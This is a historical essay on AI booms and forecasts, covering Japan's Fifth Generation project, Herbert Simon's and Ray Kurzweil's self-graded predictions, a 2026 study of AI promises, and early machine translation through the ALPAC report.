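Haigh's history traces much of AI's later recovery to methods that mainstream AI researchers had rejected. This makes it hard to argue, as is sometimes done, that the recovery vindicates the researchers of the 1980s. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, saying that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not met with any success.

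The work continued in psychology and engineering departments and in industry. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train networks with several layers by passing errors back through the network and adjusting its connections. Bell Labs used networks of this kind to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines included its system. Many of these researchers worked under labels such as machine learning and felt more comfortable outside AI. Communications of the ACM reports that even in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference, few machine learning specialists were interested in his invitation to join its programme committee.

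After the boom that began in 2012, "AI" came to mean neural networks, and the researchers who had been outside the field's elite became its best-known representatives. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had both worked on the Bell Labs system.

In Strategic Computing, DARPA had assumed that the existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Computers improved enormously, but the methods that benefited most were largely different ones. The success of deep learning is therefore poor evidence that DARPA had the right approach but tried it too early.

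A reasonable reply is that neural networks were part of AI before the symbolic researchers pushed them out. The funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting listed "neuron nets" as an area of interest, and Hinton had trained in AI at Edinburgh. Judged against that proposal, deep learning is one of the field's own successes.

### Autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the share prices of AI companies fell while the measured capabilities of AI systems continued to rise. The economist Paul Krugman says the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, fell 27% from their peak. He also says the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default has soared. The size of the fall depends on which companies are included and which day is taken as the peak. Krugman says it isn't certain that this is a real turning point.

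Past booms give some reason for concern. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) covers about 200 technology booms that required a large physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. AI resembles the booms that went bust in that investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to it, and outsiders are financing much of the construction, often with debt.

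The current AI boom differs in that customers are already paying. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. But revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years. The expert systems vendors never had such large revenues or obligations.

A fall in share prices alone would not be an AI winter, and the indicators from the earlier slump cannot yet show much about whether one has begun. Senator found that the number of papers at the main American AI conference with large language models in their titles rose from 2 in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025, but all of that rise came before the fall in share prices. Conference attendance took about thirteen years to fall from its peak to its lowest point in that slump, and Turing Awards respond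 even more slowly.

A winter can come even while capabilities are rising. XCON was still performing satisfactorily, with more rules than ever, in the year that DARPA gave up its land vehicle. A crash would not mean that the technology had failed, either. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet still went on to transform the economy. The main difference from 1987 may be who supplies the money. DARPA could cut its AI programme regardless of the stock market, whereas much of today's AI development depends on investors and lenders, so a long fall in share prices could reduce research funding more directly than it did then.

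## Japan's Fifth Generation project and its closing assessment

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which helped to prompt Strategic Computing, is easier to judge than most because its planners published numerical targets before it began and people who had worked on it published an assessment when it closed. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which funded the project, wanted Japan to build the fifth generation of computers. Engineers usually divided existing computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to very large integrated circuits.

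### What the planners promised

In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body with government support, set up a planning committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) contains the committee's findings. The committee wanted computers that reasoned with knowledge instead of mainly calculating with numbers. The computers' intelligence would "approach that of a human being", and people would talk to them in everyday language. The committee expected them to be in wide use in the 1990s.

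The central technique was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, and a rule defines a grandparent as a parent's parent. The machine can then identify Ann as Carl's grandparent without step-by-step instructions. JIPDEC measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is a single step of this kind. It estimated that existing machines ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS and aimed for 100 million to 1 billion, at least a thousandfold increase. Much of that increase would have to come from many processors working in parallel.

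The committee also set targets for what the computers would do:

- A translation system would handle 100,000 words with 90% accuracy, leaving the rest to human editors, and would cost at most 30% as much as human translation.
- A question-answering system for professional fields would know at least 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules.
- Speech systems with vocabularies of 10,000 words would take dictation, correct their own errors and hold a natural conversation.
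- An image system would store about 100,000 pictures and retrieve one in a tenth of a second on average.
- A program would play the board game Go at amateur grade 1, roughly the level of a strong club player.

Some of these targets are much easier to check than others. Games against rated opponents could show whether a program had met the Go target. But JIPDEC did not say whether 90% accuracy referred to words or sentences, and it gave no test for natural conversation.

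These were public commitments. Moto-oka presented the preliminary report as the keynote speech at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, according to the contents of the proceedings (Moto-oka, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*). A summary published the following March (JIPDEC, 1982) still listed translation, question answering, speech and images among the applications. It also called for computers with powers of learning, association and inference "just like ours".

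### The institute and its budget

In 1982 the government and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. Michard (1992) reports that it began with about 40 researchers and grew to about 200, including some foreign visitors.

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) gives the fullest closing account. Kahaner, who worked in Tokyo for the US Office of Naval Research, extracted statements by Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC and Koichi Furukawa, a Keio University professor who had helped to plan the project. Furukawa put spending at about 8 billion yen in the first three years, 22 billion in the next four, 21 billion from 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion in an extra final year. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million.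 That is less than half of what DARPA planned to spend on Strategic Computing over ten years.

### What ICOT built

ICOT started with Prolog, an existing logic programming language. It built a workstation for an extended version of Prolog and wrote the operating system in the same language. It then ran into what Furukawa called a serious problem because Prolog had no built-in way to carry out several computations at once.

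When several rules might apply, a Prolog program tries one and, if it fails, goes back and tries another. This is awkward on a parallel machine, because one processor may have to undo work that others are already using. Ueda, a researcher at ICOT, designed a language called GHC that avoids this. Each GHC rule starts with conditions, and once a rule's conditions hold, the program commits to that rule and discards the alternatives. ICOT made GHC the core of its own language, KL1. According to Kahaner, Furukawa considered GHC the achievement most important to the project's success.

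The 1981 plan had called for languages that made "trial-and-error logical inferences". KL1 was still a logic programming language, but it committed to the first workable rule, so it did not try alternatives automatically. Programmers had to write that search themselves when they needed it, which meant KL1 did less of the reasoning on its own than the planners had envisaged.

ICOT ran KL1 on a series of parallel inference machines (PIMs), with one processor per circuit board. Kahaner's summary gives no measured speed for a whole machine, but Furukawa's forecasts allow a rough estimate. He predicted that by about 2000 one board would hold ten processors and reach 20 million LIPS, 100 times the speed of PIM. If he was comparing single boards, a PIM processor ran at about 200,000 LIPS. Five hundred of them would then reach 100 million LIPS, the bottom of the target range, provided they lost no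 time waiting for one another. Furukawa did not expect a large machine to reach 1 billion LIPS, the top of the range, until around 2000, so ICOT had evidently not reached it.

ICOT released its software for free, but few outsiders could make much use of it because large programs needed ICOT's own machines. A version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow and limited for serious work. In April 1993 ICOT therefore began a two-year follow-on project to move KL1 and its operating system to standard machines.

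### The targets and the closing claims

Yamadori wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent" by March 1992. That phrase could describe almost any outcome short of total failure, so the table compares each of JIPDEC's 1981 aims with the closing accounts in Kahaner's summary.

| Aim in 1981 | Closing account in 1993 | Verdict by the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype by 1990 | Working parallel machines, with fiscal 1992 added for evaluation and improvement | Met late |
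| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 1 billion LIPS forecast for about 2000 | Lower end plausible, upper end missed |
| Logic programming as the common language | KL1, with GHC at its core | Met, but without automatic trial and error |
| Knowledge retrieval within seconds, using a database machine of up to 100–1,000 gigabytes | Research on knowledge representation, with no size or speed given | Not shown |
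| Translation at 90% accuracy and 30% of the human cost | Absent from the goals | Dropped from the stated goals |
| Question answering in professional fields | An experimental language-understanding system and work on legal reasoning | Recast as research |
| Dictation and conversation with 10,000 words | Absent from the goals | Dropped from the stated goals |
| 100,000 stored images | Absent from the goals | Dropped from the stated goals |
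| Go at amateur grade 1 | Absent from the goals | Dropped from the stated goals |
| Wide use in the 1990s | A follow-on project to spread the technology | Missed on the evidence of 1993 |
| Original research and a contribution to other countries | A new language, free software and international conferences | Largely met |

The missing targets matter because Furukawa was summarising what the committee had originally proposed. He listed the goals as developing hardware and software technologies and a prototype with a thousand processors running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. He kept the exact speed target from JIPDEC's 1981 report but left out its targets for translation, speech, images and Go. ICOT may still have worked on some of these problems, and Furukawa mentions natural language processing among its applications, but he does not claim that ICOT met the published figures.

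### Verdicts from outside

On 5 June 1992, the New York Times ran a story headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The story reported that the project had failed to meet many of its goals or to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, told the newspaper that critics had called it too reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had failed to achieve its grand goals.

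Tech Monitor reported that MITI had admitted missing its goal of building computers that would solve problems by inference the way people do. Tech Monitor also reported that most of the participating companies had built one-off prototypes but not put them into production.

The newspapers applied something close to the project's original standard on two points. JIPDEC had predicted wide use in the 1990s, and one-off prototypes fall far short of that, even if defenders could object that the press was judging a research project as if it were a product launch. JIPDEC had also asked for powers of inference like our own, so journalists were not exaggerating when they described machines that reason as people do.

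They were less fair about the free software. The New York Times contrasted the decision to give it away, even to foreigners, with the fear the project had aroused in the United States. But JIPDEC had named international contribution as an aim from the beginning, alongside helping Japanese industry, and MITI had invited foreign research institutes to take part.

Later accounts have been harsher and sometimes wrong. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the project a "disastrous failure" and claims that the government withdrew all its funding in 1992. But Furukawa's figures include 3.6 billion yen for that fiscal year, and the follow-on project came later. MITI was also starting another computer programme, Real World Computing. Unlike the government in Drew McDermott's worst case, Japan's did not abandon computing.

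Computer scientists abroad judged the project much more favourably than the press did. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for the "enormous gains" it had obtained from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the plan the most valuable part, because the Japanese had gathered the best information available worldwide and built a consensus around it. He thought the plan was as relevant as it had been in 1982, which suggests that much of it had yet to be carried out.

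Treleaven also argued that the project's main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research. Before the 1981 conference, he wrote, European companies and universities had very little contact with each other. The change in how research was organised may have been a benefit, but it came from other governments' reactions to the project and would have followed even if ICOT had built nothing.

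Several of the project's evaluators had a personal stake in their findings. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, evaluated a project that had drawn on his own work. According to Furukawa, Ehud Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog was one of the languages ICOT studied before Ueda designed GHC. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) evaluated the project from the American side. Edward Feigenbaum had co-founded three companies and, according to Communications of the ACM, had led a campaign in the 1980s to present the Japanese project as a major economic threat, so finding that it had never been formidable would have embarrassed him. These connections don't make the evaluators' technical judgements wrong, and few people without them would have understood the work well enough to assess it. But a specialist in logic programming is better placed to judge whether KL1 was a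 good language than whether Japan should have spent 54 billion yen on the project.

Shapiro had also written about the project ten years earlier, but had completely forgotten what he said. After rereading it, he changed his presentation to open with the goals as he had seen them then. These were integrated hardware and software for the major applications of the next decade, and original research that would refute the charge that Japan merely exploited other countries' knowledge.

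### Was the technical core always the real aim?

The project's leaders could argue in its defence that they had always meant to develop parallel inference technology, and that translation and speech were only examples of its eventual use. They had described it this way well before it closed. Fuchi (1987) told a machine translation conference, in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, that the project "proposes basic technologies" for future systems, including translation systems. *Outline of the Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project and ICOT activities* (Kurozumi, 1989) describes technology that would "provide the basis" for later work, and *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results* (Kurozumi, 1991) emphasises parallel processing and inference. ICOT's closing description, *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, gives the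 aim as a new computer technology that would combine knowledge processing with parallel processing using logic programming.

The founding documents partly support this defence. In 1981 JIPDEC warned that machine translation had once seemed easy but had proved too difficult. It blamed the slow progress of AI mainly on inadequate computers, and wanted a machine suited to AI early in the project so that researchers could use it. One passage describes the aim as a computer powerful enough to make translation and speech systems possible, which is a weaker promise than delivering those systems. The plan also provided for continuous re-evaluation as technology changed, so ICOT was entitled to narrow its work.

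But the same report lists "basic application systems" as the first of its seven groups of research themes, and states that these systems "will be developed" and will have their own final performance targets. It specifies the cost of translation as a percentage of a human translator's fee, which would be unnecessary if translation were only an illustration of what the hardware might one day do. The technical core was one of several aims from the start, and only later descriptions treated it as the whole project.

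The claim about training has less support in the founding documents. The New York Times credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. JIPDEC's 1981 list of the project's expected effects includes Japanese leadership in technology, a richer society, human progress and experience in organising research, but not training. The larger number also seems doubtful for ICOT alone. ICOT borrowed engineers from their employers for about three years at a time. If it had 120 researchers on average, midway between Michard's two figures, about 400 people would have passed through in ten years. The total could reach thousands only if it included engineers at the participating companies.

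A better defence appeals to the project's aim of doing original research, which Shapiro had recorded a decade earlier and JIPDEC had stated in 1981. GHC built on British and Israeli ideas but was a new language, and foreign specialists took it seriously. Someone who regarded scientific reputation as the main purpose could fairly call the project a success without changing the standard. Calling it a failure was just as fair for anyone who had expected a computer that could take dictation, translate documents and play a good game of Go.

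## Predictions graded by their own authors: Herbert Simon and Ray Kurzweil

Some evaluators of Japan's Fifth Generation project had a personal stake in the verdict. Herbert Simon and Ray Kurzweil had a bigger one because they graded their own forecasts, and both gave themselves high marks. Most of the other people who have since checked those forecasts against their original wording have graded them lower.

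### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957 Simon gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with Allen Newell, his main collaborator in early AI research. The society's journal published it at the start of 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes much of it. Simon said operations research had mostly dealt with problems that can be stated in numbers and solved by known methods, but that executives spend more of their time on other problems, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. He argued that computers could now start working on those too, using heuristics, or rules of thumb that guide a search when no guaranteed method is practical.

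As evidence he cited a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to find proofs of mathematical theorems. He also mentioned a program that played checkers fairly well, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music. He warned that successful examples were "still very few", but was willing to predict that within ten years:

1. A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
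2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. "Most theories in psychology" would take the form of programs, or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Sullivan (1997) gives the full wording of the fourth prediction in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. Conversable Economist's version stops after "qualitative statements". That shorter version could hardly fail, because nearly every psychological theory is a qualitative statement of some kind.

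Simon also told the audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this in 1957. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that in 1960 Simon expected machines to be technically capable of every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years", and to match the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". In a 1965 book he wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work a man can do", according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI forecasts.

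### How they stood in 1967

The chess prediction had clearly failed. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* puts the strongest programs of 1968 well below master level, and five years later Lighthill still compared the best of them to an English county club player. Hans Berliner, who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, laughed when he first heard the forecast. In a reminiscence reproduced in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalls that the program behind the forecast had never played a tournament game and had serious weaknesses. The prediction's exception for rules that might bar a computer does not change the verdict, since no computer was strong enough for such rules to matter.

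The prediction about mathematics required a computer to both discover and prove a theorem. The closest match Sullivan could think of in 1997 was from the year before, when software at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, which had puzzled mathematicians for more than sixty years. But a mathematician had posed the problem in the 1930s, so the software did not discover the theorem. By its original wording, the prediction failed in 1967, and a strict grader would still have marked it unmet in 1997.

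The music prediction is harder to grade because Simon did not say which critics had to approve, or how many. In the same talk, he reported that a "competent judge" found ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so a lenient grader could have called the prediction nearly true the day he made it. But one favourable opinion is not acceptance by critics, and Sullivan had no example to offer even in 1997.

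Whether the psychology prediction came true depends on what counts as a theory "in the form of" a program. Simon regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, with the same standing as differential equations in physics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this a bold claim for almost anyone but Simon. Even someone who accepted it would need to show that most theories met the description by 1967, and Simon's defenders do not seem to have counted them. The second half of the prediction is also so broad that it might cover any theory that described memory as storage and retrieval.

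The predictions of 1960 and 1965 were not yet due in 1967. The one about the brain came due in 1970 and the others by 1985, and all of them failed. The expert systems boom was close to its peak in 1985, although AGIRecord places that year in the middle of an AI winter. Still, the boom's best-known product, XCON, did only one job.

### Simon's defence

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print. Simon gave him the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again in the same position and for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

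Simon did not explain in the email why he considered the exercise successful, but on other occasions he defended the chess prediction in two ways. One was to admit that he had been off by a factor of four, as *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports. This defence keeps the "chess champion" part of the prediction and gives up "within ten years". But Simon had stated the deadline five times, once when introducing the list and once in each prediction. The defence also covers only one of the four predictions.

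His other defence was that bold predictions are good for science. Berliner recalls that whenever they discussed the subject, Simon said such predictions "galvanized the field toward certain important goals", and compared them to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Berliner partly agreed, because he thought that without people like Simon, probably nobody would have tried to make a computer play chess in a human style. This may be a good reason to make bold predictions, but it is not evidence that they were accurate. It also judges them by a new standard, since in 1957 Simon had presented his list as what would happen, not as goals to inspire researchers.

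Simon was closer to the truth than a sceptic who thought in 1957 that no machine would ever beat the world champion. His reasons held up less well. He had based the forecast on programs that imitated human problem solving, but Berliner attributes the success of chess computers, including IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, to brute force. The timing also mattered a great deal to anyone deciding which research to fund, because an extra thirty years is most of a career.

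Haigh notes that forecasts from the same era about graphics, databases and communication between computer users were also overoptimistic, but engineers eventually met and surpassed them. The AI community's approaches, he writes, "conspicuously failed to deliver on Simon's central promises". Simon's lateness was therefore fairly ordinary, but most computing forecasts did not fail as his larger claims did.

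### Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil also thought that critics made too much of dates, and he allowed for this in his grading scale. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in some detail. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year and graded 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

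Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for a prediction that had not come true by the end of 2009 but probably would within a year or two. He argued that he had specified his predictions by decade, not by year, and that his critics had said he would be wrong by decades or centuries, or that the events would never happen, rather than that he would be a few years out. He gave the example of a computer that passes the Turing test in 2033. He would lose his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which sets a deadline of 2029, but he thought people should still call his vision of the future essentially correct.

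Kurzweil was generous in judging which of his predictions were near misses, though it is reasonable to give some credit for a near miss. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In 2010 he defended this as only a few years early, because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. By his own account, that machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one in 2010.

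The total number of predictions also varies. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise", gives a breakdown of his self-assessment that covers only 108 predictions from the same book. He counted 102 of these (94%) as correct or essentially correct. The book does not number its predictions, so the grader has to decide where one ends and the next begins.

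By 2017 Kurzweil had also stopped distinguishing between his top two grades. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% of the 147 predictions "were correct" and that 78% were correct "exactly to the year". In the same interview he said that his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 had not come true.

### The volunteers' grading

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, was not satisfied with the accuracy ratings he found online, so he organised his own assessment, described in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). He split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them made a total of 531 assessments. Each of the nine received the statements in a different random order and graded them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly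 false or false.

Armstrong's instructions pulled in both directions. Some of them helped Kurzweil:

- Assessors were to count anything that came true by the end of 2011, two years after the deadline.
- They were not to mark a statement down for being trivial or obvious.

Others made it harder for him to score well:

- Assessors had to decide what words such as "most" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999.
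- They were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous.
- They were to ask whether somebody who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, reported that 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments, but averaging across the nine people changed these figures very little. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% "true" or "weakly true" and 57% "false" or "weakly false".

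Differences over timing can explain little of the gap between 42% and 86%. The volunteers allowed predictions two extra years to come true, roughly the period covered by Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category, and without that category his score for himself would still be 78%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what the predictions meant or what the world was like by 2011.

The volunteers may have been wrong about some facts. One commenter on the results suggested that they might not have known about recent products and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see if they changed their grades. They also knew whose predictions they were grading, and people who volunteer through Less Wrong are not a random sample of informed readers.

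Because the text was split into 172 statements, Kurzweil lost several points when several statements depended on one that was false. But he could gain points for very safe statements. For example, he had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, but complained that the second was only trivially true.

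The 42% figure is hard to interpret because nobody graded another forecaster by the same method. Armstrong considered it respectable because a detailed prediction can be false in far more ways than it can be true. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The judgement about self-assessment has better support, since it requires only comparing two gradings of the same book.

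### One prediction, graded twice

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to speech recognition software, although they would still use keyboards. He added that the software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists.

In his review he graded this "partially correct". He pointed out that Dragon Dictation, a phone app, had reached the market in December 2009 and quickly become popular. Its maker, Nuance, had grown out of his own first major company. He conceded that most text was not dictated but expected dictation to become increasingly common. He did not discuss the claim about accuracy.

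This was one of ten randomly chosen predictions that Armstrong graded himself before he recruited anyone else. He marked it false because keyboards were still widely used, and tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology showed that speech recognition was far less accurate than human transcription.

The prediction was right that people would still use keyboards but wrong about both dictation and accuracy. The correct part was the least informative, since hardly anyone in 1999 expected keyboards to vanish within ten years. "Partially correct" is therefore literally true, but it gives a reader little idea of how badly the main claim failed.

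This prediction was not among the 127 that make up Kurzweil's 86%, so it cannot explain why that figure is so high. A more revealing example is his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", which he marked simply "correct". His evidence included phones in shirt pockets, iPods clipped to blouses and a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. A reader in 1999 would hardly have described a phone in a pocket as embedded in the shirt. He also cited health monitors woven into underwear and a jacket with satellite navigation built into the sleeve, which do fit "embedded", but he did not show that such things were common.

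Kurzweil could give this grade only by reading "embedded" as "carried". His review has many such readings. For example, he marked "cables are disappearing" correct, arguing that he had not said they would be gone.

### The forecasts for 2019

The same 1999 book contained forecasts for 2019. Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, recruited volunteers to grade these too. The volunteers judged more than half "strongly wrong", a considerably worse result than for the 2009 forecasts.

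Kurzweil's predictions did worse over twenty years than over ten, although a forecaster who relies on long-term trends might be expected to do better over the longer period, because short-term accidents have time to average out. A commenter on Armstrong's earlier post noted that the predicted carbon nanotube computer chips were still not in prospect in 2020, while several forecasts about speech recognition and machine translation had come true only in the previous few years. The commenter thought Kurzweil had generally done much better on software than on hardware. If so, a single percentage for the whole book hides his record on software, which is the part that matters most for AI.

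Kurzweil is not unusual in grading himself leniently. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist graded his own forecasts in similar categories and rated 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, for a total of 88%. He considered Kurzweil's self-assessment sound apart from a few quibbles.

### Larger samples of predictions

Simon and Kurzweil are famous partly because their forecasts were bold, so neither is a reliable guide to what AI researchers generally expected. Three broader reviews help, although none uses a random sample.

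In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala studied a collection of AI predictions, many of which gave a date for human-level AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises their finding that the dates varied widely, showed no sign of converging, and did not differ visibly between experts and non-experts. This is good evidence that expertise did not help people agree on a date. Many of the dates had not yet arrived, so the finding does not show how many of the predictions were wrong. The sample also leaves out anyone who thought the question too uncertain to name a year.

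The 2014 paper also examines a few famous predictions individually. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting was wildly inaccurate, but the leading people in the field wrote it, and a careful observer at the time would have trusted them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked AI's prospects, was much closer to the truth. Simon's credentials would therefore have been a poor reason to believe the dates he predicted.

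Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for Coefficient Giving, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, considers how to interpret the period's optimism and compares Simon's talk with other forecasts of the time. Muehlhauser finds it unclear what Simon meant by machines with the range of the human mind, and notes that Simon gave no explicit timeline for them in 1957. In the context of the four predictions, though, he thinks Simon sounded optimistic about getting highly general AI within a few decades. The main limit of such a review is that it relies on statements that people recorded and later authors kept quoting. Striking forecasts are more likely to survive than cautious ones, so the record probably makes the period look more confident than it was.

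The largest recent count is in a Chinese study by the media group Beating, *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026; roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to understand bubbles anew"), which the business site Huxiu republished in December 2026. Beating collected 239 public predictions and promises that named a target year, starting with Simon and Newell's, and reports that about 10% came true on time.

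The figures behind that percentage need some care:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 |
| Kept late | 5 |
| Partly kept | 17 |
| Not kept so far | 89 |
| Total with a stated outcome | 124 |
| Total collected | 239 |

Thirteen is about 10% of 124 but only 5% of 239. The other 115 promises were presumably not yet due, although Huxiu does not say so. For the 89 promises that nobody has kept, the median time elapsed is already 3.7 times the time promised. Beating concludes that when somebody in AI promises a result in three years, it is likely to take ten or more.

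That rule probably reflects self-driving cars more than AI in general. Of the 239 promises, 95 were about self-driving cars, and only 6 of those came true. Elon Musk alone made 78 of the 239, mostly about cars and robots. Removing him would not obviously improve the record, because he made 5 of the 13 promises that came true on time. But his large share of the promises shows how much the result depends on whom Beating chose to include. Beating does not explain how it selected the promises, and journalists are more likely to record a celebrity's bold promise than a modest one that an engineer makes and keeps.

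Beating says the chess prediction, the oldest entry, took 39 years, or 3.9 times as long as promised, yet it gives a range of 1.8 to 3.7 times for promises kept late. Either chess was put in another category or one of the figures is wrong.

Beating regards optimistic timetables partly as a way of raising money, and argues that much research would go unfunded without them. This is close to Simon's view that predictions galvanise a field. It may be true, but an investor who relied on the date would have good reason to object if the forecaster later said that getting the date right had never been the aim.

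## Machine translation: from the 1954 demonstration to "human parity"

Simon and Kurzweil judged their own forecasts, but machine translation has had more outside scrutiny. A committee of scientists reviewed American research in 1966, and university researchers retested Microsoft's claim of "human parity" within months of its publication in 2018. In both cases the verdict depended heavily on what the reviewers compared the machine with.

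### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and the machine almost immediately printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes the event as probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had.

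Léon Dostert, who had founded Georgetown's language institute, and the linguist Paul Garvin had kept the problem very small. The dictionary held 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and gave each at most two English equivalents. The program used six rules to choose between the equivalents, change the word order or leave a word out, and these rules depended only on neighbouring items. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal". The program printed "angle" if the next item was the ending *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

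The program translated just over 60 sentences that the Georgetown team had chosen beforehand. About two-thirds were on organic chemistry and followed a few fixed patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Hutchins concludes that the rules really did translate the chemistry sentences and could have handled others of the same form. Newspapers mostly quoted the other 20 or so sentences, which covered subjects such as law and military affairs and depended on dictionary entries written specially for them.

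Reporters mentioned how small the experiment was, but they also printed Dostert's forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

The later deadline in Dostert's forecast was January 1959. Georgetown received no official money for further work until June 1956, and within a few months its enlarged team had abandoned the 1954 method. The US Air Force introduced a Russian–English system in 1959, which could generously be counted as meeting the deadline for one area of one language. But its output was rough, and Dostert had spoken of several languages. The forecast failed on any ordinary reading, although "may well be" and "important functional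 areas" leave some room for argument.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Much of its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, was about the economics of translation, including how much the government needed, how many translators were available and what they cost. The committee found no shortage of translators. It also measured translation quality in an experiment by one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll. Readers rated human and machine translations of the same Russian text for intelligibility and faithfulness to the original, and the machine translations scored lower on both.

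ALPAC took machine translation to mean producing useful text without any human translation or editing. By that definition nobody had achieved it for general scientific writing, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. Agencies that used machine output had to pay people to correct it, which removed most of the expected saving.

One of ALPAC's main arguments was a comparison with the 1954 demonstration. The Georgetown–IBM output had needed no editing, whereas the output of Georgetown's later systems did, so the field seemed to have gone backwards. Hutchins calls this comparison a mistake, because the later systems were translating texts that had not been chosen to suit them. He also describes the 1954 program as a showcase for attracting funds. It did attract them, but it also set a standard that later systems could not meet.

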